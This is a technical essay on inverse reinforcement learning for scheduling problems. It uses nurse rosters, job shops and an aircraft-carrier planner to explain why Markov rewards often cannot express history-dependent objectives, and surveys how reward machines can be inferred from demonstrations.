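Both sums contain the same four numbers in a different order, so they are equal. If both fair rosters scored above both unfair ones, the first sum would have to be larger, which is impossible. So no reward per shift can express what the manager wants. A discount factor does not help, because it shrinks both Tuesday rewards equally. A neural network would only be another way of producing the four numbers.

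Including Monday's nurse in Tuesday's state is enough. The reward can then be −1 for assigning the same nurse on Tuesday and 0 otherwise, so both fair rosters score 0 and both unfair ones score −1.

Without that memory, a reward can match the data even when it is wrong. Suppose the manager used each fair roster for 26 weeks last year. Each nurse then worked half the Mondays and half the Tuesdays, and a reward of zero for every shift reproduces those frequencies exactly. But a softmax planner with these rewards produces an unfair roster half the time. Abbeel and Ng's guarantee for matching an expert's feature totals doesn't apply here, because it requires the manager's true reward to be a weighted sum of those features.

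The problem is even harder to spot when the manager has more regular habits. If she always gives Kim Monday and Lee Tuesday, a reward of 1 for each of those assignments fits every week on record. But if Kim falls ill one Monday and Lee covers for her, the reward function still gives 1 for assigning Lee to Tuesday, so the software schedules Lee for both nights.

### Objectives that no Markov reward expresses

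In *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward*, Abel, Dabney and colleagues (2021) proved that such cases exist for several kinds of task. One kind is a *set of acceptable policies*, and a reward function expresses it if every acceptable policy scores higher from the starting state than every other policy. In one of their examples, which has the same structure as the roster, an agent has to use each of two actions in exactly one of two states. Any reward function that makes both acceptable policies optimal also makes both unacceptable ones optimal. In another, the agent has to keep moving in the same direction on a grid, whichever direction that is. Similarly, a hospital might want each surgeon to stay in one theatre all day and not care which one.

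Abel and colleagues also distinguish between making the acceptable policies equally good and merely making them all better than the rest. Suppose the only unacceptable roster is the one with Lee on both nights. A lower reward for Lee on each night puts that roster last, but it also ranks Kim–Kim above the two shared rosters, so anyone reading the fitted rewards would see a preference for Kim that the manager does not have. If the rewards make the three acceptable rosters equal, the fourth is equal too.

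To see how common the problem is, they drew 200 random sets of acceptable policies for each of many small environments, most with four states and three actions. In nearly every setting, some of the sets had no reward function, and the share without one grew as the policies in a set became less alike. Real objectives are not random sets of policies, so the experiment gives little evidence about how many of them would lack a reward function.

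Their test for a single task is more useful. It is a linear program that, in polynomial time, either finds a suitable reward function or shows that none exists. A hospital could not run it on past rosters alone, because the test also requires the set of acceptable policies. But a manager who cannot state her objective may still be able to sort a few rosters into good and bad, and for Kim and Lee that would be enough to reveal the problem before anyone fitted a reward. Abel and colleagues also show that a task can have a suitable reward function in each of two environments but none that works in both.

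*The syntax and semantics of goals* (Abel and Ho, 2026) restates a theorem by Bowling and colleagues about when a Markov reward can represent preferences over streams of observations. It can do so if and only if the preferences satisfy the four standard axioms of expected utility theory and a fifth called temporal γ-indifference. Roughly, the fifth axiom requires that putting the same event before two possible futures leaves their order unchanged and only scales the strength of the preference by the discount factor. The ward manager's preferences violate this axiom because she prefers Lee for Tuesday if Kim worked Monday, and Kim if Lee did.

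Many ordinary management targets also can't be expressed as a single Markov reward. In *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards*, Skalse and Abate (2024) consider someone who ranks policies by a rule that combines several totals, such as hours late and hours of overtime. They prove that a single Markov reward can reproduce the ranking only if the rule is equivalent to a weighted sum of the totals. Apart from degenerate cases, this excludes putting urgent patients first and using the rest only to break ties, minimizing lateness while keeping overtime within budget, and minimizing the larger of the two totals. Under the last rule, whether the planner should accept another hour of overtime on Friday depends on which total is already larger, which can't be determined from a state that omits the running totals.

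The same thing happens with risk. Suppose a customer's annoyance grows with the square of the hours she has waited this month. Her first hour adds 1 and her fourth adds 7, but a reward per hour has to penalize both equally unless the state includes the hours so far. Skalse and Abate prove that, for discount factors of at least 0.5, if two Markov rewards rank all conceivable histories alike, their totals differ only by a constant and a positive scale factor. So no other Markov reward can have a total that is the square or logarithm of the original. Abel and Ho point to recent work by Ávila Pires and colleagues that adds a "stock", in effect a running total, to the decision problem, so that an agent can aim to keep a total within a range.

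These results are about ranking all policies, but Skalse and Abate note that some Markov reward will always make a particular policy come out best if that policy picks one definite action in each state. This happened with the manager who always put Kim first. So, for IRL, a perfect fit to a planner's regular habits is no evidence that the state contains enough information. Most reward-learning methods fit a single Markov reward, and Skalse and Abate conclude that this model is misspecified in many situations, meaning that the true objective is not one it can represent.

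Adding memory to the state does not help with every such objective. An operating-theatre planner may want always to be *able* to take an emergency, whether or not one arrives. This depends on what could happen next, which no record of the past contains. Skalse and Abate show that an ordinary reward function can capture this objective in any one environment, but the function generally has to change when the environment does.

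### The case against IRL for scheduling

Gombolay, Jensen and colleagues (2018), in *Human-Machine Collaborative Optimization via Apprenticeship Scheduling*, argue that IRL is poorly suited to scheduling for two main reasons, and they prefer to learn directly which task the expert picks next. First, Abbeel and Ng's algorithm solves a complete MDP in every round, and with hundreds of tasks and tens of workers or machines there are too many states to fit in a computer's memory. Second, IRL needs a model of the environment. Methods that don't need transition probabilities need a simulator instead, which a hospital's archive of old lists doesn't provide.

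They add that approximate solutions would not make the approach work, because complex real scheduling problems are "highly non-Markovian", meaning that the next state depends on the history of actions. They say the few existing applications of reinforcement learning to scheduling had mostly assumed periodic, independent tasks. One exception allowed some tasks to precede others but left out waits, deadlines and limited resources.

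A full enough state is always Markov. Whether a process is Markov depends on how its state is defined, so the same workshop can be Markov under one description and not under another. In the extreme case, the state can be the entire history, which leaves out nothing relevant to the next step. *Expressive Temporal Specifications for Reward Monitoring* (2025) handles rewards that may depend on the entire history with less memory. It adds a monitor that updates a small memory after each step, and proves that the best policy needs only the ordinary state and the monitor's memory. Reward machines, the subject of the next section, are another such memory.

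The reply is correct, but it is much more helpful to someone who already has the reward function, who can see which past events the reward depends on and store only those. In IRL the reward is unknown, so nobody can say in advance which events are safe to forget. Storing the whole history doesn't solve the problem. Twenty jobs give about a million sets of finished jobs, but about 6.6 × 10¹⁸ possible orders in which some or all of them could have finished. Two different pasts also never lead to the same state, so an observer can learn nothing about one day's decision from another's unless the form of the reward connects them. In the tree-shaped environments that result, Skalse and Abate's limit on risk-averse rewards disappears, because the reward can depend on the whole route. But they point out that building such a reward takes detailed knowledge of the environment, and that it would not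 produce the same behaviour in any other environment.

Gombolay and colleagues also mention extended versions of the MDP and dismiss them because they "do not scale efficiently". Among the works they cite are papers from 1994 and 1999 on *semi-Markov decision processes*, in which actions take different and possibly random lengths of time and the planner decides again only when one ends. If an action brings reward $r$ and takes a time τ, the value of a state becomes

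$$V(s) = \max_a \mathbb{E}\left[\, r + \gamma^{\tau} V(s') \,\right],$$

so that rewards after a long job count for less than rewards after a short one. This suits a workshop whose jobs take 4, 2 and 1 hours, and waiting for varnish can become a single two-hour action.

Semi-Markov models change when decisions happen and how much time passes between them, but the state still has to include whatever matters from the past, so this example still needs a clock. Suppose job B has to wait for A's varnish to dry, and the planner can run C, a one-hour job, in the meantime. If she runs A and then C, B has one more hour to wait. If she runs C and then A, it has two. Both orders lead to "A and C done", and a semi-Markov model with only that in its state cannot determine when B will be ready. Nor can it represent a dislike of working two nights in a row.

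In a 2017 conference paper with the same title as the later article, Gombolay and colleagues made the narrower claim that complex temporal constraints are "often non-Markovian" and inefficient to specify or learn. This claim is more defensible, because the constraints fit into an MDP once the state includes the right clocks, and the inefficiency comes from adding them.

### IRL on an aircraft carrier

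At least one group has applied IRL to a scheduling problem written as an MDP. In *A Human-Interactive Course of Action Planner for Aircraft Carrier Deck Operations*, Michini and How wanted software to schedule refuelling, launches and landings much as a human deck operator would, so that the operator would trust it in an emergency.

Their state gives each aircraft one of nine locations, one of six fuel levels, and a mark for priority or no priority. Five further yes-or-no entries cover whether the equipment (four catapults and a landing strip) is working. For $n$ aircraft this makes

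$$2^5 \times (9 \cdot 6 \cdot 2)^n$$

states, which is about 4.4 billion for four aircraft and 5.9 × 10¹⁷ for eight. The second number is larger than the one for 20 jobs and ten clocks.

The reward was a weighted sum of 24 features, such as how many aircraft were at each location or had each fuel level. The aircraft had launch deadlines, but none of the features measured time or lateness, and the state had no clock. Michini and How avoided clocks by making taxi times random. At each step, a taxiing aircraft had some chance of arriving that depended only on the present state, so one that had been taxiing for ten minutes was no more likely to arrive at the next step than one that had just set off. Fuel worked as a rough clock for aircraft in the air, but nothing in the model tracked how close a deadline was.

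One of the researchers gave the demonstrations by playing a computer game that ran on the same MDP. He played ten trials in a safe style, refuelling fully and landing priority aircraft first, and ten in a risky style, launching early and mostly ignoring priority. Michini and How used a feature-matching method from Abbeel's later work to infer a reward function for each style, with 30 rounds of solving the MDP. With four aircraft, the learned policies resembled the demonstrations in mission time, fuel, crashes and how often the priority aircraft landed first. When they had the option, the safe policy landed the priority aircraft first nearly every time, and the risky policy did so about half the time.

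With eight aircraft the match was weaker. An exact solution was no longer practical, so Michini and How searched for good policies by trial and error in simulation, and they suspect that this weakened the learning. They also say that with four aircraft, the learned policies closely matched the demonstrations on the counts of aircraft parked, refuelling and waiting in the air to land. This overstates the match for waiting aircraft. In the safe style, their count was 0.092 in the demonstrations and 0.136 under the learned policy, almost 50% higher.

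The carrier planner shows that people can use IRL on a scheduling problem of some size, and its trouble with eight aircraft supports the objection about repeated solving. The planner does little to settle the argument about history. Because the game was the MDP, its next state and permitted moves could depend only on the MDP's state. The player could still have cared about history, for instance by taking turns between aircraft, but the styles he chose depended only on fuel, location and priority, and real deck crews may well care about more.

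### Job shops as graphs

Reinforcement learning for scheduling has changed a great deal since 2018, mainly through work on the *job shop*. *Scalable Production Scheduling* (2026) sets out the classical version, in which each job is a fixed sequence of operations. Each operation needs a particular machine for a set length of time and cannot start until the previous one ends. A machine handles one operation at a time, and the aim is to minimize the *makespan*, the time at which the last job finishes.

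*Learning to Dispatch for Job Shop Scheduling via Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Zhang, Song and colleagues, 2020) uses the partial schedule as the state. It represents the schedule as a graph with one node per operation. Arrows connect the operations of each job in order, and undirected links connect operations that need the same machine. Each time the software schedules an operation, it turns some of those links into arrows that show which operation goes first. Each node also records whether its operation has been scheduled and the earliest time it could finish. A neural network takes the graph as input and picks the next operation from those whose predecessor has been scheduled.

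The makespan is a maximum over jobs, which a sum of separate rewards per job cannot express in general. The graph avoids this problem by providing an estimate of the makespan in each state. Let $H(s)$ be this estimate, the latest of the earliest possible finishing times in state $s$. The reward for a step is $H(s_t) - H(s_{t+1})$, which is negative whenever a decision pushes the estimated end of the schedule back. These rewards add up to the first estimate minus the final makespan, because the intermediate estimates cancel.

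For example, suppose one job needs 3 hours on a milling machine and then 2 on a lathe, and another needs 4 hours on the milling machine. At the start, $H$ is 5. If the 4-hour job goes first on the milling machine, the other job cannot finish before hour 9, and the rewards add up to −4. If it goes second, both jobs can finish by hour 7, and the rewards add up to −2. The reward is Markov because the state contains enough of the schedule to compute $H$ at every step.

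The approach also handles waits with fairly little extra work. The graph already contains the finishing time of every scheduled operation, so two hours of drying just adds two hours to the earliest time for the next operation. Nobody has to list the combinations of clock readings, although the network does have to generalize across them. On random problems with 30 jobs and 20 machines, the 2020 software of Zhang and colleagues took less than two seconds per problem and produced schedules that were on average 29.2% longer than those of a standard solver that could run for up to an hour. The best of four hand-written rules produced schedules 44.7% longer than the solver's.

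Later systems extend the same idea. *Curriculum Learning with GNN-based Reinforcement Learning for Job Shop Scheduling* (2026) gives machines their own nodes and blocks any operation that is not yet feasible. *Learning Flexible Job Shop Scheduling under Limited Buffers and Material Kitting Constraints* (2026) adds nodes for storage space and a reward that accounts for both pallet changes and makespan. MDPs now routinely include precedence and limited resources, so Gombolay and colleagues' claim that MDP-based scheduling solutions exist only for simple problems is no longer true.

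This weakens their objection about time more than their objections about IRL. Zhang and colleagues trained each network for 10,000 iterations of four problems each, with a known reward function. An IRL method that retrained from scratch in each of 30 rounds, the number needed on the carrier, would train on 1.2 million problems. Starting each round from the previous round's network would probably reduce that number a lot. The software also trains in a simulator, which is easy to build when processing times are fixed and everything goes to plan. A simulator for operating theatres would need realistic overruns, cancellations and emergencies.

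The choice of state also depends on the objective the researchers started from. *Dual Representation Enhanced Diffusion Policy for Flexible Job Shop Scheduling* (2026) describes a state that drops completed operations and any machine that has no remaining work it can do. This is sensible for the makespan, since finished work affects the remaining work only through the times at which jobs and machines become free. But a planner may want to make up for a job that finished late on Tuesday, and this state no longer includes that job. There is also no standard state to use instead. *Generating Dispatching Rules for the Interrupting Swap-Allowed Blocking Job Shop Problem* (2023) notes that formulations vary widely even for the classical job shop.

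### Finding out what is missing

One can check whether a state contains enough information by splitting past visits to it according to some earlier event and comparing what the planner did in each group. If it does, the groups should differ only by chance. Splitting the ten varnish visits by the time since A ended completely separates the five idle visits from the five starts. For the nurses, one would split the Tuesdays by who worked on Monday. If the manager chose the nurse for Tuesday by tossing a coin, the choice would differ from Monday's nurse ten weeks in a row about once in a thousand tries.

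The check works only for events that someone has thought of and that the records include. If the operating lists don't show who cancelled a postponed operation, nobody can tell from them that the planner treats the two kinds of cancellation differently. Testing dozens of events also produces false alarms, for about one in twenty irrelevant events at the usual 5% threshold.

Even a clear difference does not show which part of the model is wrong. Kim may never work two nights running because the manager thinks it unfair, because her contract forbids it, or because she makes mistakes on the second night. The first reason belongs in the reward, the second in the permitted actions and the third in the transition probabilities, but all three produce the same rosters. If the hospital dropped the clause from Kim's contract, the manager would start giving her both nights only if the contract had been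 the reason.

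## Inferring history-dependent rewards from demonstrations

If the manager avoids giving one nurse two night shifts in a row because she thinks it unfair, a modeller who knows this can add the previous night's nurse to the state by hand. A *reward machine* stores that memory in a separate, often small, finite-state machine. This separation lets modellers try to infer the memory from the rosters when nobody knows the rule.

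### A machine for two nurses

Topper, Velasquez and Atia (2024), in *Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Non-Markovian Rewards*, define a reward machine as a tuple

$$(Y, y_I, \Sigma, \Gamma, \tau, \varrho).$$

$Y$ is a finite set of machine states, called nodes below to distinguish them from the states of the MDP, and $y_I$ is the starting node. Σ is a list of labels for the events the machine can react to, and Γ is a finite list of possible rewards. For each node and label, τ gives the next node and ϱ gives the reward.

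The rule that Kim and Lee alternate nights needs two labels, K and L for the nurse who works, two reward values, 0 and −1, and three nodes:

| Node | If Kim works tonight | If Lee works tonight |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody yet | 0, go to "Kim last" | 0, go to "Lee last" |
| Kim last | −1, stay | 0, go to "Lee last" |
| Lee last | 0, go to "Kim last" | −1, stay |

The roster K, L, L, K earns 0, 0, −1 and 0. The rule needs the first node because a machine with only the other two would have to start in one of them. If it started in "Kim last", it would penalize Kim for working the first night.

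### Why the product is an ordinary MDP

Suppose the ward's MDP has one state per weekday, and the action is the choice of nurse. No reward on these states and actions can express alternation, for the reason that the two-night roster showed earlier. The *product* of the MDP and the machine has a state for every pair $(s, y)$ of weekday and node, which makes 21 states. Its transition probabilities are

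$$T'\big((s,y),a,(s',y')\big) = \begin{cases} T(s,a,s') & \text{if } y' = \tau(y,\ell), \\ 0 & \text{otherwise,} \end{cases}$$

where ℓ is the label of the step, and its reward is $\varrho(y,\ell)$. (Topper and colleagues attach labels to the state an action leads to. Attaching them to the assignment is simpler here and leaves the argument unchanged.) "Tuesday" becomes "Tuesday, Kim last" and "Tuesday, Lee last". Assigning Kim on the first of these leads to "Wednesday, Kim last" and costs 1, whatever happened on earlier nights. The next state and the reward depend only on the present state and action, so the product is an MDP.

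Anyone who knows the nodes and arrows can therefore use ordinary IRL to find the rewards. Suppose the manager switches nurses on 90% of nights, regardless of who worked last. If the penalty for a repeat is the same for both nurses, the two possible next states are equally valuable, and the penalty alone explains the 9-to-1 odds of switching. Under the softmax model, the penalty is (ln 9)/β, or about 2.20/β.

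The product is an MDP only if the original transitions were Markov. *Inferring Reward Machines and Transition Machines from Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes* (Wu, Liu and Zhang, 2025) gives an example where an agent needs a key to enter a room with a toilet, and earns a reward for sitting on a sofa after visiting the toilet. The smallest machine that predicts the rewards has two nodes, for before and after the toilet. It doesn't track the key, so an agent that plans with it can't tell whether the door will open. Wu and colleagues add a second machine, a *transition machine*, to track the events that affect what happens next. In the workshop, this machine would track the drying varnish.

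They learn both machines from recorded behaviour up to a thousand times faster than earlier methods, but the records they use include the reward at every step. A ward's archive records who worked, but not how pleased the manager was.

### When nobody knows the machine

Without the rewards, the learner has to find the arrows and the rewards together from the manager's choices. Each combination of node and label needs a next node and a reward, so with $n$ nodes, $m$ labels and $G$ reward values there are

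$$(nG)^{nm}$$

machines. For the two nurses this is 6⁶, or 46,656, and a computer could try them all. With four nodes, four labels and three reward values it is about 1.8 × 10¹⁷. At a millisecond each, trying them all would take almost six million years. Many are duplicates, since swapping the names of two nodes changes nothing, but removing these only divides the total by a small number.

Topper and colleagues search this space with a Bayesian method. They first extend each demonstration record from the state-action pair of ordinary IRL to a triple $(s_i, \lambda_i, a_i)$, where $\lambda_i$ is the sequence of labels up to that decision. Following $\lambda_i$ from a candidate machine's starting node gives the node the machine would have reached. On a Tuesday after Kim's Monday, the machine above would be at "Tuesday, Kim last", while another candidate might be at a different node. Each candidate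 therefore turns the same archive into ordinary state-action pairs in its own product MDP.

The next step is to solve that product and apply the softmax model to each decision. Multiplying the probabilities gives the likelihood of the archive under the machine, and multiplying by a prior gives the posterior, up to a constant:

$$P(R \mid D) \;\propto\; P(R)\prod_i \frac{e^{\beta Q(s_i,\lambda_i,a_i,R)}}{\sum_a e^{\beta Q(s_i,\lambda_i,a,R)}}.$$

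Suppose the ward has records of ten two-night rosters, five starting with Kim and five with Lee, and nobody worked both nights of a roster. A rival machine has the same nodes and arrows as the alternation machine but only penalizes repeats by Kim. With β = 3, both machines assign a probability of 0.953 to a switch after Kim's night. After Lee's night, the alternation machine still assigns 0.953, but the rival assigns 0.5. Only the five rosters that started with Lee distinguish the two machines, and they favour alternation by (0.953/0.5)⁵, or about 25 to 1.

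The prior favours simple machines, meaning those with many zero rewards and many arrows that lead back to the same node. Topper and colleagues began with a uniform prior but found this one more useful. They give each reward a 3/4 probability of being zero and each arrow a 3/5 probability of leading back to the same node. The rival machine has one more zero than the alternation machine, so with two reward values the prior favours the rival by 3 to 1, but the posterior odds favour alternation by about 8 to 1.

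The preference for staying at the same node suits a robot that crosses many cells where nothing relevant happens, but it suits a roster less well, because every change of nurse has to move the machine to a different node. The alternation machine has only two arrows that stay at the same node, so a three-node machine with four of them starts with a ninefold advantage over it on arrows.

### Searching by annealing

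An earlier Bayesian method averaged over many sampled reward functions, but nobody knows what the average of two machines would be. Topper and colleagues look for the single best one by *simulated annealing*, a random search that accepts many bad moves early on and few later:

1. Fill in the tables for arrows and rewards at random.
2. Change each entry to a new random value with probability $p$, making at least one change. (Changing only one entry at a time left the search stuck.)
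3. Solve the new machine's product MDP and compute the likelihood.
4. Move to the new machine with probability

$$\min\left(1,\;\left(\frac{P(D\mid R_2)}{P(D\mid R_1)}\right)^{1/T}\frac{P(R_2)}{P(R_1)}\right).$$

5. Repeat, lowering the temperature $T$ and the probability $p$ every few steps, and keep the machine with the best score so far.

The search excludes machines with nodes that no sequence of labels can reach, and the machine whose rewards are all zero.

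The exponent applies only to the likelihood because, with thousands of recorded decisions and a high β, likelihoods differ so much between machines that the prior would otherwise have no effect. But the final score also uses the exponent, at the lowest temperature, so the highest-scoring machine is not necessarily the most probable one under the stated model. In the nurse example, a lowest temperature of 50 reduces the likelihood ratio in favour of alternation from 25 to 1.07, and the rival scores higher because of its prior. It would take about 170 weeks of perfect alternation to reverse this. Someone with ten weeks of data would choose a lower temperature, but that is a tuning choice, as is β, which Topper and colleagues set to 50 throughout and suggest raising if the chosen machine fits badly.

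Gombolay and colleagues' objection about repeated solving also applies to step 3. The aircraft-carrier planner needed 30 rounds, but this search needs thousands, and each requires solving an MDP $n$ times the original size.

### Three errands on a grid

Topper and colleagues tested the method on three small gridworlds, with a simulated expert who made some mistakes. In the first, the expert must reach a recharging station without touching lava, and if it gets wet, it must dry off with a towel before recharging. In the second, it must carry coffee to an office and avoid the decorations, where one move in ten slips sideways. The third has two coffee machines, and strong coffee earns a reward of 2 while weak coffee earns 1. The team ran the search three times on each task, kept the best reward machine, and trained a learner on it.

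| Task | Demonstrations | Machines tried per search | Expert's average reward | Learner's average reward | Inferred machine |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recharge | 1,000 of 25 steps | 2,000 | 1.0 | 1.0 | Missed the rule about being wet |
| Coffee | 100 of 100 steps | 1,000 | 0.55 | 0.68 | Exactly right |
| Two coffees | 300 of 100 steps | 10,000 | 1.37 | 2.0 | One wrong arrow |

The learner can beat the expert because it follows the inferred reward without the expert's mistakes. The third task has four nodes, four labels and three reward values, so finding a nearly correct machine for it in so few tries is impressive.

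In the first row, however, the search missed the rule about history, that recharging while wet earns nothing. The expert rarely recharged while wet, so the records contained little evidence of this rule. The learner still scored 1.0 because the best route has no water on it. A hospital that judged an inferred machine only by how well its rosters turned out in ordinary weeks could miss the same kind of error.

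Topper and colleagues also gave the search the correct number of nodes, the correct labels, the exact list of possible rewards and a complete model of the environment. Potential shaping still applies to the product, but the list excludes most shaped rewards because they would need values that are not on it. In a hospital, somebody would have to know that every penalty is 0, 1 or 2 before learning what the penalties are for.

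### Rules that a schedule either keeps or breaks

A logical specification, such as "nobody ever works two nights running", is another way to describe a history, and each roster either satisfies or violates it. Vazquez-Chanlatte and colleagues learned such specifications from expert behaviour alone in *Learning Task Specifications from Demonstrations* (2017), with the recharge gridworld as their running example. As Topper and colleagues describe the method, it starts from a fixed list of candidate specifications, checks every pair to see whether one is stricter than the other, and searches the resulting lattice. The list's 930 entries make about 432,000 pairs, while the 46,656 machines for two nurses would make over a billion.

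Topper and colleagues say their method "compares favorably" with this one. They estimated that the older method would take weeks or months on their problems and did not run it, so they compared running times and kinds of reward but not accuracy on the same task.

For schedules, the restriction of logical specifications to yes-or-no judgments may matter more than speed. If illness forces one repeat in a month, a specification that forbids repeats rates that roster no better than one with ten repeats. A reward machine can penalize the first roster by 1 and the second by 10. Choosing from a list of candidate specifications also fixes the form of the objective in advance. However, a manager can check a logical specification more easily, and some hospital rules are absolute.

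### Matching the order of events

Xie, Gao and Zhu (2020), in *Generalized Inverse Planning*, use the order of events instead of the machine. Their first example shows why ordinary rewards transfer badly. An agent should reach a goal without touching a bad state, and a move can go wrong with probability $p$. With a discount factor of 0.8 and a reward of 1 for the goal, the penalty for the bad state has to exceed 0.16 if $p$ is 0.1, and 0.48 if $p$ is 0.3. A penalty learned in the first environment can therefore be too small in the second, although "avoid the bad state until you reach the goal" describes the task in both.

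Their method learns a function $g$ that ranks states, and scores a plan by *Kendall's tau*. Each pair of moments in the plan counts as +1 if the later state ranks higher, −1 if it ranks lower and 0 if the two tie, and the plan's score is the average over all pairs. Suppose an operating-theatre planner always schedules children first, then adults, then infectious patients. If $g$ is 1, 2 and 3 for these groups, her usual order scores 1. Swapping the last two groups leaves two pairs in the right order and one in the wrong order, so the new plan scores 1/3. The probability of a plan rises exponentially with its score, as in the maximum-entropy method. The reward for each step depends on all the earlier states, so it is history-dependent without any nodes.

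In the bad-state example, Xie and colleagues learned from demonstrations with $p$ at 0.1 and tested at 0.3. Their agent behaved perfectly, while an agent trained with maximum-entropy IRL did not. When $p$ was below about 0.24, the two agents hardly differed, and above 0.85 neither learned anything useful. In a second simulated task, the agent had to visit three stages in a conventional order. When the new environment allowed any order, their agent's plans had a tau of 0.96 with the correct order, while the IRL agent did not learn the order. Because the comparison was with a memoryless reward, it supports remembering the order but does not show that ranking is the best way to do so.

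They also used 15 human demonstrations of folding clothes and transferred the result to garments of different shapes. They judged the folds by eye and supplied the geometric relations and the effects of each action.

Ranking works for tasks that go through a sequence once, but it can't express alternation if the state shows only who is on duty. If Lee ranks above Kim, the alternating roster Kim, Lee, Kim, Lee scores 1/3, while Kim, Kim, Lee, Lee scores 2/3. If they rank equally, every roster scores 0.

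### What the planner's behaviour can determine

Shehab, Aspeel and Ozay (2025), in *Learning Reward Machines from Partially Observed Optimal Policies*, ask how much of a reward machine a learner could recover from perfect knowledge of the expert's behaviour. They assume that the learner knows the probability of every action in every state after every sequence of labels up to some length. They also assume that the expert follows the maximum-entropy model exactly, that the labels are known, and that the number of nodes has an upper limit.

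The method builds the machine by comparing the expert's behavior after different histories. If the expert behaves differently in the same state after two histories, those histories must lead to different nodes. The check in the previous section, which splits the Tuesdays by who worked on Monday, makes the same comparison. Each such pair of histories becomes a constraint for a *SAT solver*, a program that finds yes-or-no values satisfying a list of logical conditions. The solver looks for a machine with one node, then two, and so on until it finds a machine that satisfies every constraint. Ordinary IRL on the product then infers the rewards.

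In the ward example, Tuesdays after Kim has worked and Tuesdays after Lee has worked need different nodes. The first Monday needs a third node because the manager has no preference then, unlike on later Mondays, after one of the nurses has worked. The search stops at three nodes without anyone specifying the exact number, which improves on the annealing method.

Shehab and colleagues prove that histories of length

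$$|\mathcal{S}|\,u_{\max}^2$$

are always enough, where $|\mathcal{S}|$ is the number of MDP states and $u_{\max}$ is the limit on nodes. The proof runs the true machine and the learned one side by side. Together with the MDP they have at most that many combined states, so any longer history must repeat one, and cutting out the loop leaves a shorter history that ends in the same place. For seven weekdays and three nodes the bound is 63 nights. Over 63 nights there are about 9 × 10¹⁸ possible sequences of Kim and Lee, and the theorem assumes the manager's probabilities after every one of them. In practice much less can suffice. For a robot patrolling four rooms in order, the bound is 256 steps if the limit is four nodes, but six were enough to determine the machine up to the names of its nodes.

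The guarantee is for a *policy-equivalent* machine, one that leads to the same behaviour in the same environment. A simulated block-stacking task shows how different such a machine can be from the true one. The robot earns 1 at every step forever once it has stacked the blocks correctly, and 0 forever once it has passed through a forbidden arrangement that makes success impossible. In both cases its actions no longer affect its reward, so it moves at random, and its behaviour after success is identical to its behaviour after failure. Over 1,000 machine structures with up to four nodes fit this behaviour. With a limit of three nodes, the solver found only one structure, apart from renaming, but it is smaller than the true machine.

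An operating theatre planner may be in the same position at the end of a day. Once she has cancelled the last operation, she has nothing left to decide that day, and her later choices may not reveal how much she minded cancelling it.

One optional assumption in this work would be wrong for many rosters. It requires the machine to be *non-stuttering*, meaning that it doesn't change nodes when the same label comes twice in a row, which makes sense when only the order of stages matters. The assumption reduced the number of constraints in the patrol task from 168,341 to 7,264, and Shehab and colleagues used it in all their later examples. The alternation machine satisfies it. But the assumption excludes a machine for the rule that nobody works three nights in a row, because that machine must count repeats by moving from "one night" to "two nights" on the same label.

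The earlier version used only simulated tasks and left learning from a finite number of demonstrations to later work. The journal version, *Learning Reward Machines from Partially Observed Policies* (Shehab, Aspeel and Ozay, 2025), adds a robotic arm and real data from experiments with mice.

### Learning the labels as well

Labels are the most burdensome input to supply, because choosing them means deciding which events could matter. *Active Reward Machine Inference From Raw State Trajectories* (Shehab, Aspeel and Ozay, 2026) learns them together with the reward machine. The solver must also assign each state a label, and it may use as many labels as there are states. The same bound on history length holds.

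They tested this on two tasks on simulated 4 by 4 grids: the room patrol, and picking up and dropping off goods while avoiding a danger zone. In both, the method recovered the correct grouping of cells and the correct machine, apart from the names. But with histories of nine steps, the patrol task produced 414 million constraints, which took up almost 25 gigabytes.

An active version of the method queries the expert about selected histories instead. It collects machines that fit the data so far, finds pairs of histories that about half of them send to the same node and half to different nodes, and queries how the expert behaves after each history. If the behaviour differs, this rules out the machines that send both histories to the same node, which are about half the candidates. This reduced the constraints to 292,000 and halved the running time, even though the histories were up to 13 steps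 long. In the ward, this would mean asking the manager whom she would choose after a particular fortnight. She could probably answer, but the method needs her exact probabilities, and her answer about an imagined fortnight may differ from what she would do. Shehab and colleagues call the work a foundational step, not a complete practical solution.

The labels the method finds are groups of states. If the state records only the weekday, every history of states looks the same, and no grouping of weekdays can show who worked. The method removes the need to specify which recorded facts matter, but someone still has to decide what to record.

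### Records that can never separate two explanations

More data does not always help, even with the right labels and a large enough machine. *Exact Distinguishability in Non-Markovian Decision Processes* (Murjani and Patel, 2026) proves this for models of an environment that depends on history. Its example is a freight planner who avoids a route for one period after each late delivery on it. One model predicts that lateness persists into the next period, and another predicts that it doesn't. The planner never sends anything on the route in that period, so each shipment in the archive has the same probability under both models. By Bayes' rule, the archive therefore never changes the odds between them, however many shipments it contains. A single shipment sent on the route in the period after a late delivery would provide evidence about which model is right.

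An agent can visit every memory state without learning which model is right. In one small maze, for example, a cue appears first, and only running down the corridor shows whether the environment stores it. An agent that always waits passes through both memory states equally often but gets no evidence about this.

Their algorithm takes two models and the planner's policy and runs the models side by side along the actions she might take. If their predictions differ at some point, it returns the situation and action that would distinguish them. Otherwise, it certifies that no amount of data from that policy can distinguish them. Its results matched exhaustive checking on 3,700 pairs of models, and it certified a pair with about a million combined states in under five seconds. All the tests used simulated environments, and the freight planner is only an illustration. The method compares two models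 that someone has already written down, and any reward in them is part of what the learner observes.

The theorem is therefore not about inferring hidden rewards, but the same arithmetic applies to that problem. In the earlier example, the manager always gave Kim Monday and Lee Tuesday. A reward of 1 for each of those assignments put Lee on both nights when Kim fell ill. A reward of 1 for Kim on Monday and 1 for changing nurses on Tuesday would not have put Lee on both nights, but under the softmax model each recorded decision has the same probability with either reward function. The first reward function needs no memory, so a method that prefers the smallest machine will choose it, and nothing in the archive can correct that choice.

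### How much of the fixed form is left

Reward machines remove a substantial burden from the modeller, who no longer has to guess that "same nurse as last night" is the relevant feature, because the search can construct it from a list of who worked when. When the rule has a few stages and the events are clear, this is a better starting point than a weighted sum over a state that the modeller assumes is complete.

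The remaining assumptions are easier to overlook because nobody writes them as a formula. If the labels give only each nurse's grade, and Kim and Lee are both senior, every roster produces the same sequence of labels and no machine can represent alternating between them. If the limit on nodes is too low, the annealing search still returns a machine, whereas the SAT method at least fails to find one when the behaviour it was given contradicts every machine of the permitted size.

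Fairness over a longer period is harder to infer. Suppose the manager wants Kim and Lee to have worked about the same number of nights. The machine needs 57 nodes to track a difference of up to 28 nights in either direction. With two labels and two reward values, there are about 3 × 10²³⁴ such machines, and the bound on history length rises from 63 nights to 22,743, or about 62 years. The bound is cautious, but even a small fraction of it is more nights of data than a ward could supply. A modeller who suspects that the manager tracks this difference can add it to the state as one number and fit one weight to it.

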